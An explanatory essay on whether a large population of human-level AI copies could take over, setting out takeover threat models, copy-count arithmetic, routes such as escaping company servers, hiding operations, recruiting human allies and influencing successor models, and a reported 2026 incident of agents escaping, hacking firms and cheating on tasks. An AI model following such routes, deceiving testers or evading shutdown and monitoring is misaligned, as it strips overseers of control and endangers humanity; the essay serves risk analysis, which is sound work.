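# When alignment must succeed if human-level AI could take over

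## The claim that human-level AI could be enough

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems permanently remove humanity's control over its own future, against its will. Most people who have written about the possibility imagine a takeover by superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Others argue that human-level AI would be enough. Human-level AI need not have a body, but it can do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled person can do remotely at a computer, such as writing software, trading shares or planning an experiment.

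The disagreement matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend and, above all, not seek power over humans. Nobody yet has a method that reliably achieves this. How long researchers have to find one depends partly on which systems would first be able to win a conflict with humanity.

### A single superior system

The best-known statement of the older argument is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that an AI could gain this kind of power over humans through abilities he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An ability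 counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI would not need all six at the start, because a system that was very good at AI research could build the others for itself.

In this picture, a takeover has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help to improve itself. Second, the system becomes the main source of its own improvement, which leads to an intelligence explosion in which each gain in capability speeds up the next. Third, the AI makes a long-term plan, behaves well for as long as it needs to, and escapes human control if it has to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. The second phase decides the outcome, because by the time anyone sees a conflict, the AI is vastly more capable than humans and it hardly matters how many machines it runs on.

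A good deal therefore depends on the assumption that much more intelligence brings much more power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts this assumption. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular advantage over other animals. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect, and suggests that a supercomputer might compare to a person as an elephant compares to a mouse. His objection shows that the step from "smarter" to "able to take over" needs its own argument, though it does not show that superintelligence would be harmless.

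### A large population of ordinary ones

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made an argument that depends much less on that step. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that superintelligence would be dangerous, but asks whether AI systems could overthrow humanity without ever becoming drastically more capable than people. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the systems coordinate to attempt this. Success would mean that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

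He argues that human-level AIs could take over because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. The argument depends on running many copies of one trained model at the same time. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, while running another copy of a model requires only the hardware. Bostrom observed in a 2009 answer for the online magazine Edge that each new copy also begins with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated.

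Karnofsky reasons that the first human-level system is very expensive to create but comparatively cheap to run, so whoever creates it can soon run an enormous number of copies. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid worker, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a quantitative trader. The copies can earn money to rent or buy more hardware, and they can research computing efficiency so that the same hardware runs more of them. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly produce a population in the billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

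Karnofsky compares human-level AIs to a planet of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as ourselves and growing fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if nobody on the other planet were a genius. One obvious objection is that people can switch off servers but not a planet. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a population of that size to find some way to protect itself, whether companies had spread AI through the economy or had kept it to a small share of the world's computers. The argument relies heavily on this expectation, because large numbers make a takeover conceivable but do not by themselves explain how the AIs would avoid being switched off.

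The two pictures are somewhat closer than this makes them look. Bostrom's scheme includes "collective superintelligence", which the EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Several hundred million well-coordinated human-level copies might qualify. If so, someone could argue that superintelligence still wins, and that Karnofsky has merely described a relatively easy way to assemble it. Either way, the danger could arise before any individual model surpasses the best humans, which is what matters for timing. In what follows, "superintelligence" refers to an individual model.

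Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers a more recent and more famous image in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Amodei calls the situation clearly dangerous. The image only partly supports Karnofsky's claim, because it combines large numbers with superior ability. Someone could agree with Amodei and still doubt that 50 million merely competent AIs would pose the same threat.

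### Where "several hundred million copies" comes from

Karnofsky's best-known number follows from a short calculation. Developers use computing power, or compute, in two ways. Training compute is what it takes to create a model. Inference compute is what it takes to run the model once it exists. The usual unit for both is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. If a developer spends as much compute on running a model as it spent on training it, then:

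copies = training compute ÷ (compute to run one copy × running time)

According to Karnofsky's footnotes, training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The same compute could run 300 million copies for one year, or 100 million for three. Karnofsky says several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

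The formula does not give the number of copies that could run at once, which depends on the hardware's speed. For a given amount of training computation, a shorter training run implies faster hardware. If a set of chips needed a year to perform 10³⁰ operations, it could run about 300 million copies at once. If it needed only 100 days, the training time that *Counting AGIs*, a later post on the same question, assumes throughout, it could run about 1.2 billion. Both figures assume that the hardware is as efficient at running models as at training them, which is generous.

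The result is an illustration from 2022, not a current estimate. Karnofsky took the framework from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute human-level AI might need. He picked values that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and describes the report as a bounding exercise. He assumed that running the AI takes about a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times the compute available by 2036 under the report's central estimate.

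Seemingly small changes to such inputs change the answer greatly, sometimes in an unexpected direction. The more compute human-level AI takes to train, the more copies the formula yields, because the developer must have gathered more hardware to train it. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson on the biological-anchors report's median for training, which comes to about 10³⁵ FLOP. Combined with that report's central estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run a copy, this gives some 3 trillion copy-years. The research group Epoch AI lists the model Grok 4 as the largest known training run in a set of key figures with data up to late 2025. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. If a run of that size had produced human-level AI, and each copy needed as much compute to run as Karnofsky supposes, the same compute would support only about 160,000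 copies for a year.

Davidson applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4. He estimated that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies hardware capable of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. GPT-4 needs around 10¹² FLOP to produce one token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, so the hardware could produce 3 million tokens per second. Counting 10 tokens per second as one human-equivalent, he arrived at 300,000 copies. GPT-4 was well short of human level, so the figure measures only how much text the hardware could produce, not how many people it could replace.

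People also disagree about how the gap between training and running costs will develop. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* at first doubted the gap, but largely came round to Karnofsky's view after checking it another way. A bigger model costs more per token both to train and to run, so model size roughly cancels out and the gap depends on the amount of training data. For the price of training, a developer can generate about as much text as the model learned from. But the same reasoning suggests that the gap stops widening once developers run short of new data, whereas in the biological-anchors framework it keeps growing with capability. On the commenter's account, the number of copies rises early and then levels off, while the quality of each copy keeps improving.

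Newer estimates start from the chips themselves, so they don't require guessing the size of a future training run. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The figure covers only the tasks that AI could do at the time. Epoch compared the tokens OpenAI could generate in a day with the tokens that a day of human work would take. Dividing the same compute by the estimated power of a human brain gave only about 100,000 workers, a difference of a factor of 70.

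A year later, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents built on efficient open models. The agents would be only as capable as those models, and the chips belong to many owners, whereas Karnofsky imagined a single developer. But the top of the range for frontier models is within a factor of two of his 300 million, which he reached by a quite different method. His total no longer looks far-fetched as an order of magnitude, though this doesn't show how capable or well coordinated the copies would be.

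### What would follow for alignment

Karnofsky says that all this concerns what AIs could do if they tried. He discusses whether they would try in a separate Cold Takes post, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* He argues that disaster is likely by default if developers train powerful systems by trial and error, much as they do today, and take no specific countermeasures. Human judges sometimes reward wrong answers they believe and penalise right answers they don't, which favours systems that tell judges what they will accept. Control over the world would also help with almost any aim a system might end up with. Many people who accept that AIs could defeat humanity reject his argument about whether they would try, and Karnofsky notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI run from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

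Whether human-level AI could take over is also disputed. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists objections to the standard argument for existential risk from AI, including doubts that AI systems would be superior enough to overpower humanity. If this doubt is reasonable for superhuman systems, it is stronger for human-level ones. One of the LessWrong commenters asked why AIs belonging to rival companies would trust each other enough to revolt together, and argued that most tools for building such trust would also help humans oversee them. Another said that slave revolts have historically failed, and also doubted that the scenario would arise, because they thought AI was unlikely to stay at human level for long.

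If Karnofsky is right despite these objections, the latest safe date for alignment may come before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom's account already requires some of this work early, because people have to shape the seed AI before the intelligence explosion begins. But in his account, a flawed human-level system is dangerous mainly because of what it might become. While it stays at human level, its developers can study it, retrain it or shut it down, and it would probably fail if it tried to resist. If a large enough population of human-level copies could take over, that period of relative safety would end sooner. A flaw that developers had planned to fix before superintelligence could be fatal while every model was still no smarter than its makers.

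The "may" reflects two uncertainties. Turning a single human-level system running on a few servers into a population takes hardware, money and time. And if superintelligence follows the first human-level system within weeks, the earlier date and the later one are nearly the same.

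## What makes a takeover possible: capability, copies and access

A single human-level AI system running on a few servers could not take over, but several hundred million copies of it with access to banks, factories and military equipment perhaps could. Each copy is only as intelligent as the single system, so the danger does not begin at a particular level of intelligence. The takeover threshold is the combination of capability, number of copies, speed and access at which an attempt would have a real chance of succeeding against the defences that exist at the time.

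The threshold depends partly on what counts as success. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, defined a takeover in a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026 (reported in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By his definition, AIs have taken over if they pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and if anybody who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. AIs could meet this definition without killing anyone, and without doing any physical work that people kept doing for them.

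### What raises and lowers the threshold

A more capable model needs fewer copies to achieve the same thing, and it can do some things that no number of weaker copies could. Many tasks can be split up, so a thousand engineers can check a large body of software much faster than one. But a thousand mediocre chess players can't together play as well as a grandmaster, and a plan that overlooks the opponent's best reply may fail however many people worked on it. Nobody knows how much of a takeover would consist of tasks that can be split up, or therefore how far extra copies could make up for lower ability.

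Speed partly works like extra copies. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while a model can work all of them, so a rough measure of the labour available is:

workers' worth of labour = copies × speed relative to a person × (168 ÷ 40)

A million copies working at human speed would do the work of about 4.2 million people, and at ten times human speed the work of 42 million. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This is weak evidence of how fast a whole model thinks, because a model performs an enormous number of operations for each word it produces. The essay also observes that current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any human, which is better evidence.

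Speed also helps with plans in which each step depends on the one before, where extra copies do not help much. Faster work leaves the other side less time to notice and respond. Neither speed nor extra copies help much with physical delays, such as waiting for concrete to set or a ship to arrive.

Access covers everything a system can affect, including money, computers, laboratories, machinery, weapons and the people who act on its advice. AIs would not need to seize all of this, because people hand much of it over in normal business. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that a person who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AIs replace them, the plotter no longer needs that human cooperation. The same would be true if the plotters were the AIs themselves.

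The number of AIs that could contribute to a takeover depends on how well they coordinate. Copies of one model probably share the same dispositions, so they can more easily act together without lengthy negotiation. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and chose leaders. This is not a neutral account, because Yudkowsky co-wrote the book of the same title, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But it suggests that AIs can coordinate well before they can survive being found out, since none of these groups lasted.

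Coordination between the AIs of rival companies is more doubtful because of the problem of trust raised earlier. The LessWrong commenter who raised that problem under the Cold Takes post was not satisfied by Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs could email one another, and asked what would stop a human from pretending to be an AI and asking about the plan. Trust is also a problem for much more capable systems. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on a different LessWrong post, expected several misaligned superintelligences to join forces and share the gains. Another commenter replied that one of them might do better by helping humanity defeat the others in return for a larger share. Finnveden agreed that his conclusion was not certain, but doubted that humanity could credibly offer that much.

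The threshold for a takeover is higher when there are defences such as computer security, monitoring, the ability to shut systems down, and other AIs that remain loyal to people. People also need to be able to agree on what is happening. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's worry that AIs could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action to regain control, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI, or a government or company abusing AI.

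AIs may also build the defences. In a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which misaligned AIs take over, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that good defensive technology could thwart even a superintelligence. Abram Demski, commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo posted in 2025, objected that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, so they could fail to produce the crucial defence or produce a poor version of it. Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that a company's staff could ask human experts for their own list of promising defences, and treat a great idea that the AI had missed as some evidence of misalignment. This check should work better on human-level AIs than on superintelligent ones, because human experts can still judge a human-level AI's work.

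How much each factor matters depends on the others. A hundred million brilliant copies confined to a sealed computer could do very little, while a thousand copies in charge of a country's weapons might do a great deal. A change in any one factor can therefore be enough to make a takeover possible.

### Having no option, and choosing not to take it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two situations. In one, AIs have no option to disempower humanity, because any attempt would fail whatever they wanted. In the other, they have the option, and humans stay in control only because the AIs choose not to use it. People may not notice when the world passes from the first situation to the second, because the AIs keep doing their jobs, but the AIs' motives matter far more from then on. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) is about how to give AIs motives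 that are safe enough for the second situation. Carlsmith also hopes to use the time before that point, when AIs can already help with safety research but still lack the option to take over.

Carlsmith adds that this dependence comes in degrees. It increases as more paths to disempowerment open up, as fewer AIs are needed to follow one of them, and as those AIs need less coordination. If the only path requires nearly all the AIs of five rival companies to act on the same day, humanity depends on their restraint, but a few loyal systems could spoil the attempt by refusing or by warning somebody. If any of a hundred separate groups could succeed by itself, humanity depends on every group behaving well.

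If each of the hundred groups independently has a 1 percent chance of making the attempt, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the attempt needs all hundred to join in, the chance is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But real AIs would not be independent. Copies of one model are likely to share any flaw, which makes a joint attempt far more likely than 0.01¹⁰⁰. If only a few different models are in use, 63 percent is too high, because the groups would tend to go wrong together or not at all.

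### Three routes to the threshold

In an appendix to the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky describes two ways human-level AIs could become able to take over. He assumes the AIs are hostile and stresses that the details are speculative.

He expects that, by default, people will create most of the conditions for a takeover themselves. Companies run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and the AIs spread into management, transport and perhaps the armed forces. They behave well nearly all the time, much as a discontented population avoids revolt until it has a real chance of success. Some incidents occur, but the world does not stop using AI because of them. Most of the AIs run in a few places, which people could attack or shut down if the plan became obvious, so the AIs need a base that is safe from shutdown. They might get one through human allies, by hiding what they are doing on a company's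 own servers, or by using military equipment that people had already put them in charge of. They could then build up the base until governments hesitated to attack it, as governments now hesitate to attack many fairly small countries.

In Karnofsky's other scenario, people are much more careful and restrict human-level AI to a tiny portion of the available computing resources. He thinks this is in many ways more dangerous, because the rest of the world's computers are still there, and anyone who can rent enough of them can run a large number of AIs. Karnofsky borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks. A single AI that escaped could find a few human allies, earn money, rent computers and make more copies, with hardly any other AIs competing for the same machines. From outside, the operation might look like people running a financial business.

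The arithmetic of doubling explains some of his concern. Growing from one copy to a hundred million takes about 27 doublings, and growing from a thousand copies takes about 17. Cutting the starting population by a factor of a thousand therefore adds only ten doublings, or ten weeks if each took a week.

Still, the scenario is less convincing for a large AI population than for a small one. Even at the top of the Epoch AI range described earlier, a hundred million frontier-model copies would take up more than half the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027, and somebody would surely notice. An escaped AI would have to stay much smaller, run far more efficiently, or stop hiding at some point. The careful world would also have given AIs less control over machinery and weapons. Karnofsky argues persuasively that a small population could grow, but it is harder to say whether it would be more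 dangerous than a hundred million AIs that people have already installed everywhere.

Christiano's scenario from November 2026 begins inside an AI company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his main short-term worry, that companies are increasingly automating AI development. More and better AI labour then goes into making the next systems, so capability can rise very quickly where few outsiders can see it. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises how a group of AI agents could then gain effective control of the company and copy itself to computers outside. Billions of copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within a year.

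The AIs in this story start with much of what Karnofsky's AIs have to acquire. They already have a lot of computing power, work side by side, and help build their own successors. Ajeya Cotra describes a similar route, which Steckler (2026) quotes and then criticises in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. In her version, governments and militaries may fully depend on the company's systems by the time the AIs control the company, so the last step takes less force.

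Christiano's scenario only partly supports the claim about human-level AI. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he describes superintelligent systems, "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of controlling. Human-level copies doing a company's research would start with the same colleagues and many of the same permissions, but it is much less clear whether they could go on to overthrow a government.

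### One model in three settings

Suppose a company finishes training a human-level model that works at human speed, and nobody changes it afterwards. Suppose also that the model is misaligned and would take control if it could. The table compares three ways of using it.

| | A thousand isolated copies | A million copies doing one company's research | A hundred million copies across the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
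| Capability per copy | Human level | Human level | Human level |
| Labour, in workers' worth | About 4,200 | About 4.2 million | About 420 million |
| Access | A sealed test system | The company's code, computers and future models | Money, businesses, infrastructure, some machines and weapons |
| Coordination | Easy inside the test, useless beyond it | Easy, with one employer and shared tools | Harder, with many owners and different tasks |
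| Main human defences | Switching off one system | Company monitoring, shutdown, the government | Many separate owners, but a very costly shutdown |
| Option to disempower humanity | No | Disputed | Plausible, if enough copies coordinate |

The thousand isolated copies meet only the capability condition. They might deceive the people testing them, but they have no way to use that deception to gain power over anyone else.

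The million copies inside the company also have numbers, coordination and unusually valuable access, but they have no army and probably little money of their own. The company could switch them off if their managers caught them, so they would first need to extend their reach by escaping or by influencing the models that replace them. Someone who takes Christiano's route seriously will think these advantages are enough to put the copies near the threshold, while someone who trusts the company's monitoring or the government's ability to step in will disagree.

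The hundred million copies have by far the widest access. Their labour would equal that of about 8 percent of the world's working-age population of roughly five billion, and many people would depend on them. Their main difficulty is coordinating across thousands of employers, some of whom would be watching. If they managed this, people could no longer count on stopping them by shutting down a few buildings.

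The model is the same in every column. If the hundred million copies are over the threshold and the thousand are not, the company and its customers crossed it by deploying the model more widely, without training a new one. A sound safety test of the thousand copies would not show that the hundred million were safe.

### Whether the threshold is well above human level

Many people doubt that any of these populations could take over. Steckler accepts that AI agents escaping their test environments and hacking companies are a serious concern, but he doubts that such events lead towards AIs overthrowing governments by military force. He thinks hard power is much more difficult to seize than the standard stories suggest, and that poorly controlled military AI is a more pressing danger. Others have given more specific reasons for doubt, based on physical capital, institutions and the unevenness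 of AI abilities.

Physical capital matters because AIs need electricity, chips and repairs. One commenter on the Cold Takes post argued that AIs which destroyed civilisation would soon lose their power stations and stop running. To replace people, they would need enough robots to run something like the economy of a city, which the commenter put at many thousands of human-like robots at least, and probably around a million to be comfortable. The commenter added that current robots were nowhere near good enough and that people would notice anyone building that many. Another commenter thought this overstated the problem, since the AIs could run on existing chips and salvaged parts for decades. Both were considering a world without people, but AIs that ruled through threats, bargains or captured institutions could leave people running the power stations, and this would satisfy Christiano's definition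 of a takeover. The difficulty would then be getting a great many people to keep obeying them.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, but gives routes involving only the leader of an AI company just 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and be able to intervene. These are partly gut estimates, and they do not apply to misaligned AI because they concern human plotters and assume that superintelligence arrives and alignment is solved. A government able to notice and intervene would still be an obstacle to misaligned AI, as long as it does not already rely on the AIs it would have to stop.

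Davidson wrote in the comments on Buterin's essay that large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build, so defenders whose AI was six months behind should still be fine. Kokotajlo thought six months was probably too far behind. His view depends on progress being very fast and on the leading AI finding a strategy the defenders had not foreseen. Both assumptions are less plausible for a population of AIs that stays at human level, so Davidson's point is stronger here than in the original exchange.

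AI abilities are also uneven. A system may write excellent software and still lose track of a long plan, or fail at jobs that involve handling objects. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, but robots will do only simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If a takeover requires a long list of skills, an AI can't succeed until its weakest skill on that list is good enough. Doing well on average is therefore not enough to make a system human-level. Unevenness is a weaker objection to the premise that human-level AI could take over, because that premise concerns AI that can do roughly any remote job. A system whose weakest remote skill had reached human level would probably be far above human level in many others,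 which would make it more dangerous than the phrase "human-level" suggests.

If the objection is right overall, hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could do serious damage but could not disempower humanity. Developers could study and correct misaligned systems in wide use until models were well beyond human ability. The deadline for alignment would stay close to where Bostrom's account puts it, just before superintelligence. But the protection would come from scarce robots and independent institutions, and people could remove it without improving the model, by building many robots or by handing the work of soldiers and officials to AI.

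## How much earlier the deadline falls

How much earlier alignment has to work depends on two processes that follow the first human-level system. Companies run more copies of it and give them more access, while researchers, and increasingly AIs, develop better models. The deadline moves earlier only if the copies become able to take over before anyone builds superintelligence.

### A formula for the shift

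Let H be the date of the first human-level AI. Let L, the scale-up lag, be the time from H until human-level copies have the numbers and access to cross the takeover threshold. Let G, the length of takeoff, be the time from H to superintelligence.

If only superintelligence could take over, the deadline for alignment would be H + G. If human-level AI could do it too, the deadline is H + L or H + G, whichever comes first. The deadline therefore moves forward by:

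shift = (H + G) − min(H + L, H + G) = max(0, G − L)

H cancels out, so the shift is the same whether human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2047. The shift can't be negative, because if superintelligence arrives before the copies are ready, the deadline is still the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who thinks human-level AIs could never take over, however many there were, can set L to infinity, which also makes the shift zero.

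If takeoff lasts a year and scaling up takes six months, the deadline falls six months earlier. If takeoff lasts eight years and scaling up takes three, it falls five years earlier. If takeoff lasts only six months and scaling up would have taken two years, the deadline does not move.

So the premise that human-level AI could take over matters most when takeoff is slow. This is compatible with the usual view that a slow takeoff is safer, because the shift measures only how late someone would be if they had planned for superintelligence alone. If human-level AI arrived in January 2027 and takeoff took six months, everyone would face a deadline in July 2027, whatever they believed about human-level takeover. If it arrived in January 2035 and the eight-year takeoff followed, the deadline would be January 2038. That leaves much more time, but anyone who had planned only for superintelligence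 would be expecting a deadline in 2043.

The formula understates the shift in two ways. It treats a superintelligence as able to take over on the day it arrives, but one might need time to gain access of its own. If that took S years, the shift would be max(0, G + S − L). The formula also leaves out improvements to models during takeoff, which could let AI somewhat better than human cross the threshold before a purely human-level population would.

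Nobody knows G or L, and putting an average guess into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose L is two years, and takeoff is equally likely to last six months or eight years. The shift is then either zero or six years, which averages three. Using the average takeoff of 4.25 years would give only 2.25. The six-year shift matters most for planning, because in the other case the premise doesn't change the date.

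### How risk builds up over a long window

When the shift is more than zero, it is also the length of the window in which human-level AIs could take over but superintelligence has not yet arrived. A simple way to estimate the danger is to assume a constant hazard, h, the yearly rate at which takeovers would happen during that window.

Divide a window of t years into n short steps. The chance of a takeover in each step is about h × t/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − h × t/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−h × t), which gives:

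risk over the window = 1 − exp(−h × t)

| | Takeoff (G) | Scale-up lag (L) | Window | Risk if h is 2% a year | Risk if h is 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly short takeoff | 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Long takeoff | 8 years | 3 years | 5 years | 9.5% | 39% |
| Superintelligence first | 6 months | 2 years | None | 0% | 0% |

A hazard of 2 percent a year adds up to a risk of nearly 10 percent over five years. A six-month window would need a hazard of 20 percent a year to be as dangerous. The zeros in the last row leave out the risk from superintelligence itself, so that case may still be dangerous.

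Using a constant hazard assumes that every year brings a fresh chance of disaster. This is less reasonable if the danger depends on one fact that stays the same, such as whether the model in wide use is misaligned. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it is, and that a misaligned population would take over at a rate of once a year. The risk after t years is then 0.1 × (1 − exp(−t)), which is about 4 percent after six months and just under 10 percent after five years, so a window ten times as long carries only about two and a half times the risk. In practice, companies replace their models often, and each new model might have a flaw that the last one lacked, so the real risk probably lies between the two calculations.

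If the hazard also changes over time, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces h × t. If people learned enough to halve the hazard each year, starting from 8 percent, the sum would never reach 16 percent and the risk would stay below 15 percent, however long the window lasted. If the hazard started at only 2 percent but doubled each year as AIs gained control of more machinery and weapons, the risk over five years would be 46 percent. A long window is therefore not always very dangerous, but a low risk in its first year is poor evidence that it is safe.

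### How long takeoff might last

People were arguing about G long before anyone had a near-human-level system. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins with a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as agriculture and industry did, with each invention making others possible. The argument now centres on what happens when AIs do AI research.

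Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs find more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data. These gains produce better AIs, which find further improvements. If this loop continues over many orders of magnitude before it stalls, the world might get about ten years of progress in six months. If it stalls early, progress again depends on building more chips and collecting more data, and G probably lasts for years.

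Erdil gives the loop a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. These figures can't be converted directly into values of G, because they also depend on when the loop would start. Someone who thinks the loop is unlikely within three years could still expect a very fast takeoff in 2035. But Erdil doubts the loop itself as well as its date, which suggests a G of years. That is closer to the eight-year example, where the premise matters a great deal. Erdil's dates may also have changed. Patel opened an earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", but Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040.

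Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a more detailed forecast in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. He expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and to beat all humans at any job in about 2033. He says that if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect the second milestone probably within a year, which is shorter than the two or three years between his forecast dates.

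This is consistent, because the gap between two medians need not equal the median gap. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, AI automates research in 2028 and outperforms everyone in 2029. In the second, the dates are 2031 and 2035, and in the third they are 2032 and 2033. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, but the median gap is one year. Anyone who estimates G by subtracting published medians may therefore overestimate both the length of takeoff and the size of the shift.

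Greenblatt's median guess is that automated research would produce four or five years of AI progress in a single year. Patel asked what that would take, using the period from OpenAI's GPT-3 to Anthropic's Mythos as an example. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Greenblatt thinks Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many. To make that much progress in a year without more hardware, AIs would have to find improvements that made up for a thousandfold shortage of compute. Greenblatt accepts that this means overcoming steeply diminishing returns.

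He thinks it is possible partly because much of AI research is easy to check. A company can train a model on thousands of small experiments, such as reaching the same performance with less compute, and can measure partial success. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with one another. Patel objected that some advances, such as scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with more compute and data), were new ways of thinking that quick experiments might not teach AIs to find. Greenblatt replied that machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He thinks AIs mainly lack good researchers' intuition about experiments, and that they are already acquiring it.

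By November, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers the objection that AI progress depends on data that AIs could not produce themselves. He describes a study of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, which found that better data explained more of the improvement between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which did not require experts in other fields. AIs that were good at machine learning could presumably do the same. However, the study used public pre-training datasets, and human experts may matter more in later stages of training.

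Other evidence suggests a slower takeoff. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. They tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This weakens the case for a short G if progress needs such research. It matters less if, as Greenblatt and Patel argue, AIs can make a lot of progress by improving things that are easy to measure.

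### What the shortest forecasts imply

Forecasters often start counting from a point other than H. Patel imagines a year of very fast progress that begins with a system that is good at AI research but still can't do most jobs. By the end of that year, systems would be as generally capable as humans, and they would soon be better than humans at everything. Much of the acceleration would therefore happen before H, and G could be well under a year.

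*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses two milestones that raise the same problem. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly when it would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters all think the first will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

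A Superhuman AI Researcher might be poor at other work, so it need not be human-level in the sense used here. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything has certainly passed human level, though it may not yet be far enough ahead to count as superintelligence. H therefore probably falls between these two milestones or close to one of them, and the forecasters see a substantial chance that both will arrive by the end of 2027. This suggests that G could be months, plus the time AI needs to go from beating the experts to far surpassing them. The deadline would move only if L were even shorter than that.

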